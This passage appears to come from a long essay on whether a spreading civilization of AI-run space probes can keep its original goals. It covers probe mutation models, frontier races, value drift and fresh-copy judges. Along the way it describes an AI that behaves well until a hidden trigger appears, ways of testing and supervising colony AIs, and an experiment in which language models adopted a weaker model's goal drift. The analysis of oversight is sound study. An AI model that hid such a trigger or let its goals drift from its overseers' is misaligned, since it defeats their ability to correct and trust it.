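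The term β*xy* in Chen and colleagues' model lets every altered probe meet every original, regardless of distance, so the model can't contradict Wiley's point about the frontier. The two results fit together fairly well. In any system that both kinds can reach, the altered probes take over, while the originals stay ahead of them at the edge if they are fast enough. Chen and colleagues expect the altered probes to eventually produce their own predators. The galaxy would then fill with successive waves of probes, each using the previous one as raw material.

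The model also gives the altered probes the advantage by definition, because it treats them as the predator and defines the predator as the side that gains from encounters. It doesn't determine which side would be better armed. If the originals had better weapons, the gains and losses in the equations would swap sides. The originals would then keep growing in number, and the altered probes would survive only because copying errors kept producing a few new ones.

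Chen and colleagues asked whether predators could explain the absence of probes. They concluded that predators could not, because the galaxy fills with probes with or without them. It makes little difference to their conclusion that these are no longer the probes the civilization sent, but that change would be a disaster for the civilization.

### Should a changed probe shut itself down?

The same difference in aims affects the advice Chen and colleagues give to designers. They think it would be a mistake to program any kind of "kill" code. Such a code would be an obvious safety measure. Designers define how much a probe may differ from the originals and still count as "self", and a new probe outside that range stops gathering resources or switches itself off, as damaged cells often do.

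Chen and colleagues worry that a kill code ties the system that recognises relatives to the one that gathers resources, so a single mutation could damage both. The probe might stop recognising the originals and also lose the ability to mine, so that it could get resources only by consuming them. In the equations, that means *A* = 0. The two populations would then go through cycles or settle at fixed numbers, and the probes would stop multiplying exponentially. With separate systems, a mutant is more likely to keep mining, replace the originals and carry on spreading, which they describe as the wanted behaviour.

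Designers would want this behaviour only if they didn't care whose probes fill the galaxy. When *A* is zero, the originals survive. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the altered probes have a high death rate, which a partly effective kill code could cause, and the populations settle at five originals for each altered probe. In another, with a far higher death rate, there are about 24,000 originals for each altered one. A civilization that wanted to stay united should prefer either outcome to a galaxy full of altered probes, even though it would grow more slowly. If the kill code works properly, the altered probe never becomes a predator.

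Two possibilities still complicate the case for a kill code. Chen and colleagues may be right that linking the two systems makes predators more likely to appear. A mutant that has lost the ability to mine could also regain it later, which would bring back the result in which the originals die out.

If each probe compares its offspring only with itself and allows a difference of 1 percent, 100 generations of small changes could add up to a completely different machine without any test failing. Comparing every probe with the first master avoids this, but the test will also reject improvements. Colonies 100 light-years apart can have versions of the master that differ by a century of legitimate updates, and a strict kill code would shut down whichever colony had received the latest update. Testing for a valid signature from the centre would be safer than testing for resemblance, although a signature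 proves only that the centre approved the file, not that the machine is running it correctly.

The parent should do the testing, because a probe with damaged judgement can't be trusted to judge itself. Wiley, following the physicist Frank Tipler, would have engineers design parents to test their offspring and never activate an altered one. This works if the parent is sound and wants the original design to continue. A parent that has decided to change the design will pass its altered offspring as healthy.

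### Changes that nobody would call errors

All these models treat change as an accident. Kowald says that probes will never change their minds or question their mission. In Chen and colleagues' model, originals turn into something else at a fixed rate, *B*, which doesn't depend on what the originals think. Those are reasonable simplifications for a machine with a fixed program. But if random damage has a 10⁻⁶⁶ chance of getting past the hash, nearly all the changes that spread will be ones that somebody made on purpose or that faulty equipment let through. None of these models includes an estimate of how often a colony of intelligent AIs would decide to edit its master.

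Wiley comes closest to discussing this. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that no sensible civilization would build self-replicating probes, because a mutant might turn the whole galaxy into copies of itself. Wiley answers that an advanced probe would be at least as intelligent as a human and would notice if its offspring were dangerously abnormal. He argues that if we can't imagine a group of brilliant and wise humans behaving like a cancer as they explored the galaxy, we shouldn't expect it of such probes either. This reasoning works against Sagan and Newman, but it also counts against the probes staying united, since it is hard to imagine the same group of humans spreading over thousands of light-years and still agreeing about everything after a million years.

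The models also count only very large effects. To explain why we see no probes, predators would have to remove nearly all of them, everywhere, in every civilization that ever launched any. But a single colony that abandons the centre's goals and founds others is enough to divide a civilization, even if it keeps mining asteroids and leaves its neighbours alone. Every one of these equations would still count that colony among the originals.

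## Competition at the frontier

A colony that drops the centre's goals starts with a single star. How much more it takes depends on whether its descendants spread faster than everyone else's. Hanson (1998) argues in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* that, given enough time, the descendants of whoever moved fastest will hold the frontier, whatever the first settlers wanted. The first colonists to reach an empty star keep it, and orders or warships sent from behind take too long to catch up with them.

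Hanson wanted to explain why the sky looks empty. Astronomers had tended to assume either that life fills every niche it can reach or that mature civilizations lose the urge to grow, and he wanted a model that didn't depend on guessing which was right.

### How the race works

In the model, a colony chooses how long to stay at its star, how many seeds to launch, how tough to make them, and how fast and how far to send them. A seed is whatever founds the next colony, and could be as small as a grain of pollen or as large as a battleship. If the colony stays for *s* years and its seeds travel a distance *x* at speed *v*, the time from one landing to the next is

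*T* = *s* + *x*/*v*.

The number of daughter colonies it can expect is

*G* = *R*(*s*) / (*C* × *A*),

where *R*(*s*) is what the colony can spend after *s* years, *C* is the cost of a seed, and *A* is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. The lineage advances at an average speed of *x*/*T*. The frontier goes to the strategy that makes *x*/*T* as large as possible while keeping *G* at 1 or more.

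A frontier colony therefore leaves only one successor on average, however many seeds it launches. If it left two, it would have resources to spare, and a colony that launched sooner with fewer seeds could pull ahead without dying out.

A hypothetical example shows why speed beats fertility at the frontier. Suppose a colony can build 10 seeds in one century or 100 seeds in three. The stars are 10 light-years apart, the seeds fly at a tenth of the speed of light, and one in ten survives. A hasty colony leaves one successor on average every 200 years, so its lineage advances at 0.05*c*. A patient colony leaves ten every 400 years and advances at 0.025*c*. After 4,000 years, the hasty lineage is 200 light-years from home and the patient one is only 100. The patient lineage could have ten billion colonies by then if there were enough stars, but fewer than 20,000 lie within that distance. Many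 hasty lineages die out on the way, but the survivors still reach each new star first.

In Hanson's model, a colony that is still growing quickly gains more by waiting, so he expects seeds to leave only when local growth starts to slow. Tougher seeds are worth far more than ordinary ones. If the risk of destruction is the same for every light-year, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth as much as a million that are twice as penetrating, or a thousand that are four times as penetrating. Colonists who fall behind find the good stars occupied, stay longer at each stop and drop further back, but they keep trying to return to the frontier instead of building anything lasting.

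Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. A region could look almost untouched after the frontier had passed, which might explain why our own surroundings look that way. This suggests terrible waste, though he never estimates what share of the galaxy's resources the race would use up. He also allows that slower waves of colonists with different preferences, perhaps descended from mutants in the first wave, could use what the first wave had ignored.

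### What the race needs

All of this requires colonies to differ, because selection has no variety to act on if every colony keeps a faithful copy of one master. Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or can mutate, that each colony is free to act on its own, that nobody enforces property rights over empty stars, and that the process has gone on long enough for selection to dominate.

Ten years later, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson described a civilization very like that as the exception to his theory. A strong central government would keep all colonists to nearly the same personality for a million years, and each colonist would work to stop neighbours, descendants and even future selves from departing from that personality. The civilization might then expand at whatever pace that personality preferred, even a slow one.

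Colonies with identical master copies can behave differently. One at a rich star might launch after 100 years, while another at a poor star needs 500. The first colony's line gets ahead, but only because of the star. Its daughters don't inherit this advantage, just as they don't inherit the techniques the shipyard's AIs learned on the job, so a daughter that lands at a poor star will also need 500 years.

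Hanson's argument requires enough variation in personality, enough generations of colonization, and enough stability of personality from one generation to the next. Selection depends on stability because a colony that edits its master to expand faster gains little if its daughter colonies keep changing at random. Good error checking prevents those random changes, but the methods that would keep the centre's master intact through thousands of generations would also preserve an altered one.

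He assumes that no seed can reliably cross a million light-years in one flight, so the fastest way to go far is to stop often. Armstrong and Sandberg's direct launches violate that assumption. They leave only two or three generations between the home system and the last star, so little selection occurs at the frontier.

The centre's power to intervene also changes over time. While the home system is growing or inventing quickly, it can send later, better ships to overrun colonists who leave without permission. Once technology stops improving and everyone has it, a colony with a long head start can keep its lead. The colonies most dangerous to unity are therefore those that break away after progress at home has slowed. Hanson claimed only that there was at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5 percent of our descendants.

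Hanson suggests that intense competition could even favour cooperation on a small scale, within "threads" of related colonies that spread along one path outward. Threads would keep out strangers and avoid sending two seeds to the same star, and the better ones would slowly take over more of the frontier. A civilization could end up as many well-disciplined lineages, each united internally and competing with all the others.

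### Winning first and spending later

Shulman answered Hanson in 2012, and Assadi knows of no earlier argument of this kind (*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*). Shulman imagines two civilizations that start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible. The Locusts seem bound to win because they devote no resources to happiness.

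But the Eudaimonians can postpone happiness until they have expanded, at nearly full speed, to the most distant accessible galaxies. Until then, their probes do what Locust probes do, except that they also carry an instruction to pursue happiness afterwards.

A probe already has to carry an AI, star maps and the designs for an industrial economy, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a million terabytes). Shulman guesses that the extra instructions would add about a billionth to that. Engines, shielding and factories would probably weigh far more than the memory, so he puts the loss of speed at perhaps a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. He considers that gap negligible compared with random differences in the spacing of stars or the damage from collisions.

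If the rivals start 10 light-years apart, the Eudaimonians have a 10-light-year lead in the direction facing away from the Locusts. A speed penalty of one part in a billion would use up that lead over 10 billion light-years. In other directions the lead is smaller and runs out sooner. The table shows how much of a sphere 10 billion light-years in radius the slower side would reach first, assuming that both sides start simultaneously and that space is uniform and not expanding.

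| Speed penalty | Ground lost over 10 billion light-years | Share of the sphere for the slower side |
|---|---|---|
| One in a trillion | 0.01 light-years | just under 50 percent |
| One in 10 billion | 1 light-year | 46 percent |
| One in a billion | 10 light-years | 12.5 percent |
| One in 100 million | 100 light-years | about 0.01 percent |
| One in a million | 10,000 light-years | about one part in 8 billion |

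Shulman's estimate is a thousand times below the break-even point, and it would still be below that point if the probe were nothing but memory. A billionth more data would then mean a billionth more mass, but with the same launch energy, this would slow a probe traveling at 0.99*c* by only about two parts in 100 billion.

The argument depends on the reachable universe being finite. Over a trillion trillion light-years, a lag of one part in a trillion would put the Eudaimonians a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts could surround them. But because space is expanding, only galaxies within some billions of light-years are reachable, so such small differences have little time to add up.

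Carrying their goals slows the Eudaimonians very little, but acting on them early slows them much more. Suppose a colony spends 1 percent of its launch energy on happiness and launches its probes with the rest. At 0.99*c*, the probes fly about 0.018 percent slower, which puts them 1.8 million light-years behind over the full distance. To keep the loss of speed within one part in a billion, the colony could divert only about 6 joules in every 100 million. The Eudaimonians therefore have to postpone almost all spending on happiness for billions of years.

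In the comments on Shulman's post, Hanson agreed that somebody who controlled a large part of the early frontier could end up with a large part of whatever remained unburned, provided they competed as aggressively as the rest at first. But he thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that patience.

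It seems right that nobody has to resist temptation if the colony's AIs have no wish to stop early, but they do have to keep the instruction to stop. The race doesn't reveal whether they have kept it, because a colony that has lost it behaves exactly like one that still has it until the day both are supposed to stop. Losing the instruction brings almost no competitive advantage, since keeping it takes very few resources, but it brings no disadvantage either. Whether the Eudaimonians' goals survive therefore depends mostly on how accurately they are copied and on whether anybody decides to edit the master copy.

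Shulman also suggests that, instead of a description of the good life, the probe could carry a shorter instruction to obey whatever commands are sent after it. A civilization that hadn't finished deciding what it wanted could then leave at once and send its conclusions later, whereas other designs would fix the goals before departure. The centre might like Shulman's instruction even more, since it would keep final authority, but the colony would have to recognise a genuine command and still be willing to follow it.

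Hanson pointed Shulman to a part of his 2008 essay that comes close to the same conclusion. A lineage can stay competitive even if it occasionally leaves a few colonists far behind the frontier, where they give up the race and develop what is there. Once established, they can repel invaders with far fewer resources than the invaders would need to attack. A region's long-term inhabitants would therefore be whoever the first wave happened to leave there. Hanson says that the race selects only weakly against leaving them, and that their habits could be somewhat arbitrary. If so, competition determines who reaches a region first but has much less influence on what they do with it. Probes that all carried the same plan for settling down could leave behind a fairly uniform civilization, even if competition at the frontier was ruthless.

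Joe Carlsmith returned to this worry in a July 2025 talk in San Francisco on whether goodness can compete. He argued that values such as beauty and the prevention of suffering might be inherently less competitive than "locust-like" values, meaning the pursuit of growth and power for their own sake. One commenter guessed that leaving agents with locust-like values entirely unchecked would lose about 20 percent of the future's value, and wanted serious precautions if space combat turned out not to favour defenders strongly enough.

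### What could stop the race

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Farming is the example from the past. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, though nobody decided this should happen.

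Assadi thinks a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent such a future. It is hard to see what could prevent it if all three were missing. That gives a lower bound on the probability, conditional on humanity surviving that long:

*P*(evolutionary future) ≥ *P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong coordination) × *P*(no strong defensive advantage).

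Each probability assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. Assadi doesn't give figures, but if each safeguard has a 50 percent chance of working, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5 percent. At 80 percent each, the minimum is 0.8 percent.

In a civilization with local masters, the centre is the obvious candidate for a world government. Assadi thinks AI could make such a government more durable, because AIs needn't age or die and somebody could restore a drifted AI to an earlier state. A master copy makes that reset easy, but if a colony has edited its master, the reset depends on somebody there being willing to restore the old version. Assadi also points out that a world government could last a million years and still rule for only a tiny fraction of the time available.

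Coordination without a ruler has sometimes worked. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved along one spot each day so everyone had a turn at the best ones. They policed the system themselves, and a fisher in the wrong spot was easy to see. But if a colony launches more seeds than it promised, a neighbour 100 light-years away won't see the launch until the seeds have had a century's head start.

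Identical masters would help with coordination, since settlements with the same goal have less to fight over. But the same text may not give them the same goal, as with the two settlements that want one comet. Settlements could still race for empty stars if each master included an instruction to secure them for the people of its own settlement.

A defensive advantage lets a group ignore its competitors. Before ocean-going ships reached them, hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans didn't have to become farmers to keep their land. A colony that nobody can conquer can likewise pursue its goals, however uncompetitive they are. This protects what colonies value but doesn't keep them together, because a disloyal colony can hold off the centre in the same way that a loyal one can hold off a hostile lineage.

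### Do fixed goals wear down?

Shulman assumes that a probe can keep its final goal unchanged while it becomes as capable as any rival. Philosophers call the general idea the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts that such agents are possible but doubts that they would last under competition.

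The essay's standard example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips. As the AI learns, its picture of the world changes, and it must repeatedly work out what counts as a paperclip. It must keep treating paperclips as its ultimate goal even after discovering that the goal was an accident of its training. It must also refuse changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable. It has to compete with AIs that avoid these problems because they value intelligence and open options directly. The essay concludes that selection favours goals like theirs.

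An older post, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, argues more bluntly that an AI that doesn't spend resources on useless paperclips would get better at surviving than those that do, and would eventually displace them. The post compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. Shulman has a good answer, which is that a patient paperclip maker would make no paperclips until the race was over.

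The 2026 essay is harder to dismiss. It grants that an AI can do science and collect resources "for now", but argues that selection also depends on whether its motives hold up as it reflects and changes. Shulman's figure of one trillionth includes storing the instructions, but not interpreting them or defending them against revision. Nobody has measured how much effort that would take. If it slowed expansion by even one part in a hundred million, the Eudaimonians would lose nearly everything to rivals who started 10 light-years away.

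Every competitor needs speed, so a probe can keep that overhead low by leaving its final goal, such as making paperclips, unread in a sealed file while it races. A dormant probe doesn't think about that goal or anything else. The essay's argument is stronger against colonies that stay awake and redesign themselves for millions of years.

The essay treats lock-in as the strongest objection to its argument. An AI with a foolish goal might win once and then suppress all rivals permanently. The essay answers that the winner would still have to repair itself, watch for surprises and police its descendants, all of which reward intelligence. In later discussion, one critic suggested that keeping power might not be so hard, and that a stable singleton could exist before expansion into space began. The author cited Rome, the Mongols and the British Empire in reply, and predicted that any such power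 would either keep becoming more capable or break up into competing parts.

The people in those empires disagreed with one another, and outsiders were ready to exploit their disagreements. A singleton whose parts all run the same master would be different. Selection among its parts couldn't begin until they differed, though it could still stagnate or make a fatal mistake.

The dispute was partly about definitions, since several critics thought the orthogonality thesis concerned only which minds could be built and had never predicted which would win. It is also unclear whether intelligence would decide the winner. One reader, citing ants, suggested that huge numbers of simple agents that copied and changed quickly might beat a few brilliant ones. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) argues that human values came out of harsh competition for scarce resources. This leaves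 some hope that competition could produce values we would recognise, though they still wouldn't be the ones the centre wrote into the master copy.

The essay's position would change if increasingly capable AIs kept their original training targets through major changes in how they understood the world, or if agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that pursued intelligence. Experiments could test both possibilities over short periods, but they could hardly show what happens over a million years of self-revision.

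### A split that starts from one edit

If a civilization's masters are all identical, selection can't act on them until somebody edits one or a fault gets past the checks. Selection can then favour the change only if it affects how the colony expands. A colony that rewrites its laws on inheritance may have left the centre's lineage, but it won't reach the next star any sooner. Daughter colonies also have to copy the change, neighbours have to be unable or unwilling to stop them, and there must be empty stars left to settle.

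Even then, selection can be slow. Imagine that the frontier has spread 1,000 light-years from a home in the middle of the galaxy's disc, and that one colony on it adopts a faster policy. If established colonies can repel invaders, as Hanson assumes, the faster lineage can't cross occupied territory. It has to spread sideways along the frontier. Each edge of its territory then turns through an angle, in radians, of

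√(*f*² − 1) × ln(*D*/*d*),

where *f* is its speed divided by everyone else's, *d* is the distance from home at which it appeared, and *D* is the frontier's distance now. The shares below are for the moment when the frontier reaches 50,000 light-years, and include the 10 light-years of frontier that the colony held to begin with.

| Speed advantage | Share of the frontier |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 57 percent |
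| 1 percent | 18 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 6 percent |
| One in a million | 0.3 percent |
| None | 0.2 percent |

Faster predatory probes could surround the originals by moving through occupied systems, but strong defences make a takeover much slower. A lineage that is 1 percent faster would still hold less than a fifth of the frontier at the galaxy's edge, unless other colonies made the same change independently.

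The bottom row, where a colony has no advantage, matters most for unity. Such a colony keeps its share of the frontier, and its territory widens as the frontier moves outward. Chance might eliminate it or enlarge it. If it held on to its 0.2 percent, it would finish with about 160 million of the galaxy's hundred billion stars, all running an edited master. A civilization can therefore split without selection, but selection determines how large the breakaway part becomes. Policies that hold loyal colonies back are the most likely to make it large. If the centre banned expansion altogether, any colony that ignored the ban would have an advantage far greater than 10 percent.

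## The same goals aboard every probe

A colony that edits its master copy can spread the change through a large part of the galaxy. But colonies might never want to make such an edit if all their AIs had the centre's goals and kept them. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report from the research group Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that even colonies too far apart to communicate could keep the original goals if each expedition leaves with stable values. Colonies that meet later may have found different ways of pursuing those goals, but they could settle such differences by rules that both have carried since they left.

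### Staying true without news from home

The argument has three premises. A colony must store its goals exactly, which error correction makes easy. Its AIs must keep acting on those goals while they learn and adapt. And because no one will come to inspect the colony, it needs its own ways of noticing when an AI has changed.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the premise about storage solid but are less sure that the AIs will keep following the goals. Error correction keeps a program running correctly, but it can't prevent changes that result from running correctly. A colony's AIs constantly have to learn new facts and habits. If an AI's goals aren't cleanly separate from the rest of its mind, as Hanson suspects and as seems true of humans, learning something new could also change its goals.

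Goals also depend on concepts that can change. An AI ordered to keep people safe needs some idea of what a person is. After 1,000 years among simulated brains, partial copies and merged minds, it might apply the word "person" quite differently while still accepting every one of its orders.

The three authors know of no credible objection to total stability, though they can't rule out every source of drift. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They are most confident about a civilization that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop changing. A new colony can't do that, because it has to learn to live around an unfamiliar star.

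Distance also rules out the arrangement the authors tentatively prefer for complicated goals, in which one central group of AIs interprets the goals and all the others only have to want what that group wants and ask when they are unsure. They warn that if different parts of the system keep their own versions of the values, the versions are more likely to diverge and cause conflict. But a question sent between stars can take millennia to answer, so each colony needs its own interpreter. Their argument that colonies would keep the original goals therefore relies on local interpreters, the design they like less.

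### Fresh copies as judges

Suppose a colony is 3,000 years old and its AIs have come to believe that partial copies don't count as people. To find out whether their values have drifted, the colony can switch on a fresh copy of the original master, explain the case and ask for a ruling. The fresh copy's values can't have changed over the 3,000 years because it wasn't running. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

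But the judge has to learn a lot of history before it can understand the question, and whoever writes the briefing can influence the answer. Finnveden and colleagues would switch on several judges, give each a different summary with the arguments in a different order, and let them discuss the case and advise on how to brief others. If the ruling depends on the order of the arguments, something has gone wrong. They would also have less-informed copies question better-informed ones. If a copy hears a fair summary of its successor's views and is sure they break a rule it never wanted broken, the successor has probably drifted.

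A majority vote among judges removes random errors. If each judge independently has a 10 percent chance of going wrong, a majority of eleven goes wrong about once in 3,400 cases. But if all eleven read the same slanted history, they may all make the same mistake, which the vote won't correct.

Some experimental evidence suggests that this weakness is real. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested language models that were told to maximize the profits of a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market. Recent models mostly kept to the goal under pressure to abandon it, but they often adopted the drift of a weaker model when they were given its record. A trading game is very different from an interstellar colony, and future AIs may hold their goals more firmly. Still, a fresh judge reading the records of drifted predecessors would be in much the same position as those models.

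Supervision and testing would catch some of what the judges miss. A colony's researchers could work under copies of themselves that spend much less time on the subject, and every new idea would need those copies' approval. The supervisors might not understand everything, but they could stop a catastrophe. Testers could also put an AI through simulated emergencies to see whether it stays loyal.

Some situations are impossible to simulate. For example, an AI could plan to behave well until it sees the two prime factors of a certain enormous number. Testers can't find the factors, so they can't stage the test, but somebody who chose the primes beforehand could reveal them at any time. The authors propose supervising an AI whenever it meets something that nobody could have tested, or examining its internal workings directly. They think a determined institution could probably develop AIs transparent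 enough to examine this way.

The colony's own AIs have to do all this checking. If a few testers go wrong, the others can raise the alarm and reset them, but if everyone drifts slowly in the same direction, there may be nobody left who thinks a fresh judge is necessary. Bringing in a new judge every century, whether or not anyone asks for one, would help as long as the colony kept to the schedule.

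### Copies that agree to be deleted

In 2010, Shulman suggested replacing emulations (simulated human brains) with fresh copies before experience could change their values. He expected this to work in superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations whose members would accept deletion for the sake of shared aims.

Most people would object to this, but Shulman expected some to accept it because of their views on personal identity. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Somebody who agrees might regard being replaced by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening out. Others might accept deletion for the sake of a cause that the remaining copies will continue, as soldiers accept death. Shulman also expected competition to favour groups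 that accept this, because they could do every short job with a copy saved at its most alert.

This works best for jobs that need little preparation. For longer ones, he suggested saving a new copy once it had learned what it needed, then making later workers from that copy. If a colony's history adds one month of essential reading every century, then after 10,000 years a fresh copy of the original needs more than eight years of study before it can start work. If the colony deletes every copy after a year, none will finish studying. The colony could let copies live longer or save better-educated ones as templates, but an AI's values could change during eight years of study, and every copy made from it would inherit any change.

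Hanson doubted that shared values were worth so much trouble. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he observed that evolution and human organizations often produce strong loyalty within small units such as a brain or a team, but much less within a species or a nation. He expected that finding and removing differences in values would take a lot of resources, and thought property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the cooperation Shulman wanted. For example, an emulation could agree before being copied that each copy's life would end when it could no longer earn enough to support itself.

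His doubts about shared values are stronger across interstellar distances, because colonies around different stars will have to adapt to very different conditions. But his alternative also works less well there, because a colony that breaks a contract with a partner 100 light-years away won't hear a complaint for 200 years and may never face a court. Shared goals are therefore more valuable between stars than within a city, even if they are harder to maintain.

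Shulman thought emulations would have to unite under a single authority before they dispersed in space, because uniting afterwards would be infeasible. In later work with Finnveden and Riedel, he allows that such an authority could fix its goals first and then send out colonies it would never hear from again.

### Predicting a colony nobody can reach

Two colonies with the same goals might still send their only ships to the same empty star and leave another unvisited, because they had no time to ask each other. *Far Coordination* (DragonGod, 2022), a pseudonymous post, suggests that each colony could work out what the other will do. An AI is a computation, so the same AI with the same inputs will make the same decision anywhere, just as two plus two makes four on Earth and in Andromeda.

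A civilization could use this in two ways. It could copy its decision-makers and give the copies the same positions in the new colony. Or the centre and the colony could choose their leaders separately, and each could keep simulations of the other's leaders. A colony that wanted to know how the centre would react to a discovery could then ask its simulations of the centre's leaders.

Both colonies could divide the two stars by running the same program, which assigns each ship a star so that the total travel time is shortest. If they give it the same facts, each will know where the other's ship is going without exchanging a message. But suppose a fire destroyed one of the ships last year, and only the colony that lost it knows. The other colony still assumes both ships are flying, so it leaves one star for a ship that will never arrive.

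Colonies that are still in contact could avoid this by ignoring recent news. If they are 100 light-years apart and report everything to each other, each knows the other's situation as it was a century ago. If both use only facts at least a century old, they will have the same inputs and make the same decisions, although both may know that those facts are out of date.

Without contact, the AIs have to guess. If a decision depends on ten facts about the other colony, and an AI guesses each one correctly 95 percent of the time, it will get all ten right only 60 percent of the time. With 100 facts, that falls to 0.6 percent.

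The simulations also go out of date. DragonGod recognises that the real leaders will learn new things, change their values, die or lose power, while the simulations show them as they were when the colony left. It proposes freezing the leaders' values and ways of making decisions, or writing them into a constitution that nobody can change. Citizens who remained free to change might eventually stop sharing their rulers' values, so the freeze might have to apply to everyone. DragonGod concludes that a civilization cannot both coordinate reliably at any distance and let its values drift.

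Prediction also doesn't give two colonies a common aim. If each wants the same comet for its own people, they might predict each other perfectly and still both prepare for war. It could help that their AIs are copies. Suppose sharing the comet gives each colony 50 units of water, while a fight wastes most of it and leaves each with 20. If only one fights, it gets all 100 and the other gets none. An AI that treats its rival's choice as fixed will fight, because it gets 100 instead of 50 if the rival shares, and 20 instead of none if the rival fights. But exact copies in identical situations will choose alike, so each colony gets 50 or each gets 20, and an AI that reasons this way will share. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, and real situations are rarely identical, since one colony will usually be closer to the comet.

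### Goals that change with the colony

An instruction like "protect this colony" leads to quarrels like the one over the comet, while "bring about X" gives every colony the same aim. Philosophers call a goal agent-relative if what counts as achieving it depends on who has it. Finnveden and colleagues point out that humans have many such goals, so copies of one human brain could come into conflict, each pursuing its own happiness.

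The centre could test for this before launch by asking copies of the master, each assigned to a different colony, to rank several possible futures. If the copies agree on all the facts but rank the futures differently, their goals depend on where they are.

| Instruction in every master | Same aim everywhere? | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Protect this colony | No | Colonies fight over anything scarce |
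| Do what the people here want | No | Colonies diverge as their people do |
| Obey the centre | Yes, if all recognise the same centre | Two places claim to be the centre |
| Protect the home planet | Yes | Distant colonies have nothing useful to do |
| Protect every colony | Yes | Colonies disagree about who is in most danger |

A goal that concerns only the home planet would also limit how far a civilization had reason to spread. Bostrom argued that even a superintelligent AI with such a goal would gather resources across the universe, to build better computers and stronger defences at home. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, replied that this stops being worthwhile where nothing a colony sends can ever get home. If the frontier advances at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, the share of the civilization's final volume that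 can exchange at least *n* messages with home, counting each direction separately and starting with the colony's first report, is

1 / (1 + *nv*)³.

Probes travelling at nearly the speed of light could send a message home from only one-eighth of the volume they can reach, and could also receive a reply in only one twenty-seventh of it. Unless our understanding of physics is wrong, the seven-eighths from which no message could get home would be worthless to an AI that cared only about its home planet. If the probes travelled at about a quarter of the speed of light, half the volume they could reach would be worthless to it.

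Olson contrasts this with a civilization in which each colony finds its own reason to settle the next galaxy. That civilization would keep expanding no matter how much its goals drifted, as long as each colony saw some value in the next step. Steady expansion therefore isn't evidence that colonies still agree about anything else.

Colonies that all wanted to protect every colony would have less to fight about. Each would still spend most of its time looking after itself, because no other colony is close enough to do so. But it would give up a disputed comet if another colony needed the water more. Any remaining disputes would be about the facts, which can be hard to agree on after a long separation.

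### Two lineages meet after 10,000 years

Suppose two lineages left home with the same master copy and the same goal, to keep as many people safe as possible. After 10,000 years apart, they meet at a star prone to flares and have to decide whether to build habitats there. They will build only if the design is more likely than not to be sound.

When the two lineages left, both put the odds that the design was sound at 3 to 1, based on the evidence from home. Since then, lineage A has seen evidence that is four times as likely if the design is sound as if it isn't. Lineage B has lost several habitats, and its evidence is 20 times as likely if the design is unsound as if it is sound. Both have reasoned correctly from what they know, but A now thinks there is a 92 percent chance that the design is sound, while B puts it at 13 percent.

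If they pool their evidence, and neither lineage's observations depend on the other's, the odds that the design is sound are

3 × 4 × 1/20 = 0.6,

or a probability of 37.5 percent, so they don't build. They have to combine the observations themselves and not just their conclusions. Multiplying A's final odds of 12 to 1 by B's final odds of 3 to 20 gives 1.8, a probability of 64 percent, and they would build. This is a mistake, because it counts the evidence from home twice.

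In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two ideal reasoners start from the same assumptions, their opinions must be the same once those opinions are common knowledge between them. Lineages from one master have the advantage of starting from the same assumptions, but they may lose it if they spend 10,000 years changing how they weigh evidence.

Each lineage would also need to trust the other's records. Neither has a motive to lie if they still share the same goal, but neither can be certain that they do. Shulman suggested a way for rival groups of copies to police a treaty, which might also let the lineages check each other's archives. Copies from both sides would form a joint inspection team, running inside a program that both sides could examine. The team could send only short, public messages, which would make it hard to pass on secrets in code, and its members would regularly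 return to a saved state.

The lineages could instead switch on the original master and let it decide. If each has kept a sealed copy, they can compare the two bit by bit. A match would be strong evidence that neither lineage had altered its copy since they separated. If the copies differ, the comparison won't show which is genuine, though a copy from a third lineage might.

The original is a good authority on what the founders meant by "safe", but its knowledge of flare stars is no better than theirs was. Without a briefing, it would put the chance that the design is sound at 75 percent, and the lineages would build it. Given both sets of records, it should arrive at 37.5 percent, the same figure as pooling gives, if it can follow 10,000 years of science and the summaries are fair.

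Voting by number of copies gives a worse answer. Say A has a billion copies and B has 100 million, and every copy votes for its lineage's view. A wins by ten to one, although its billion copies have read the same records and have no more evidence than one copy would. B can win by making more copies. If it doubles its numbers every year and A's stay the same, B will have a majority within four years. If A also doubles every year, both will have 16 times as many minds to support after four years, and the result will be unchanged.

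Even unselfish AIs would be tempted to make extra voters. B's copies believe that people will die if A wins, so they would see adding voters as a way to save lives. Counting only the copies that existed before the meeting wouldn't solve the problem if the voting rule had been in the master from the start, because both lineages would have had 10,000 years to make extra copies. Giving each lineage one vote would reward lineages for splitting.

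| Rule | Chance that the design is sound | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pool the evidence | 37.5 percent | Don't build |
| Multiply the two conclusions | 64 percent | Build |
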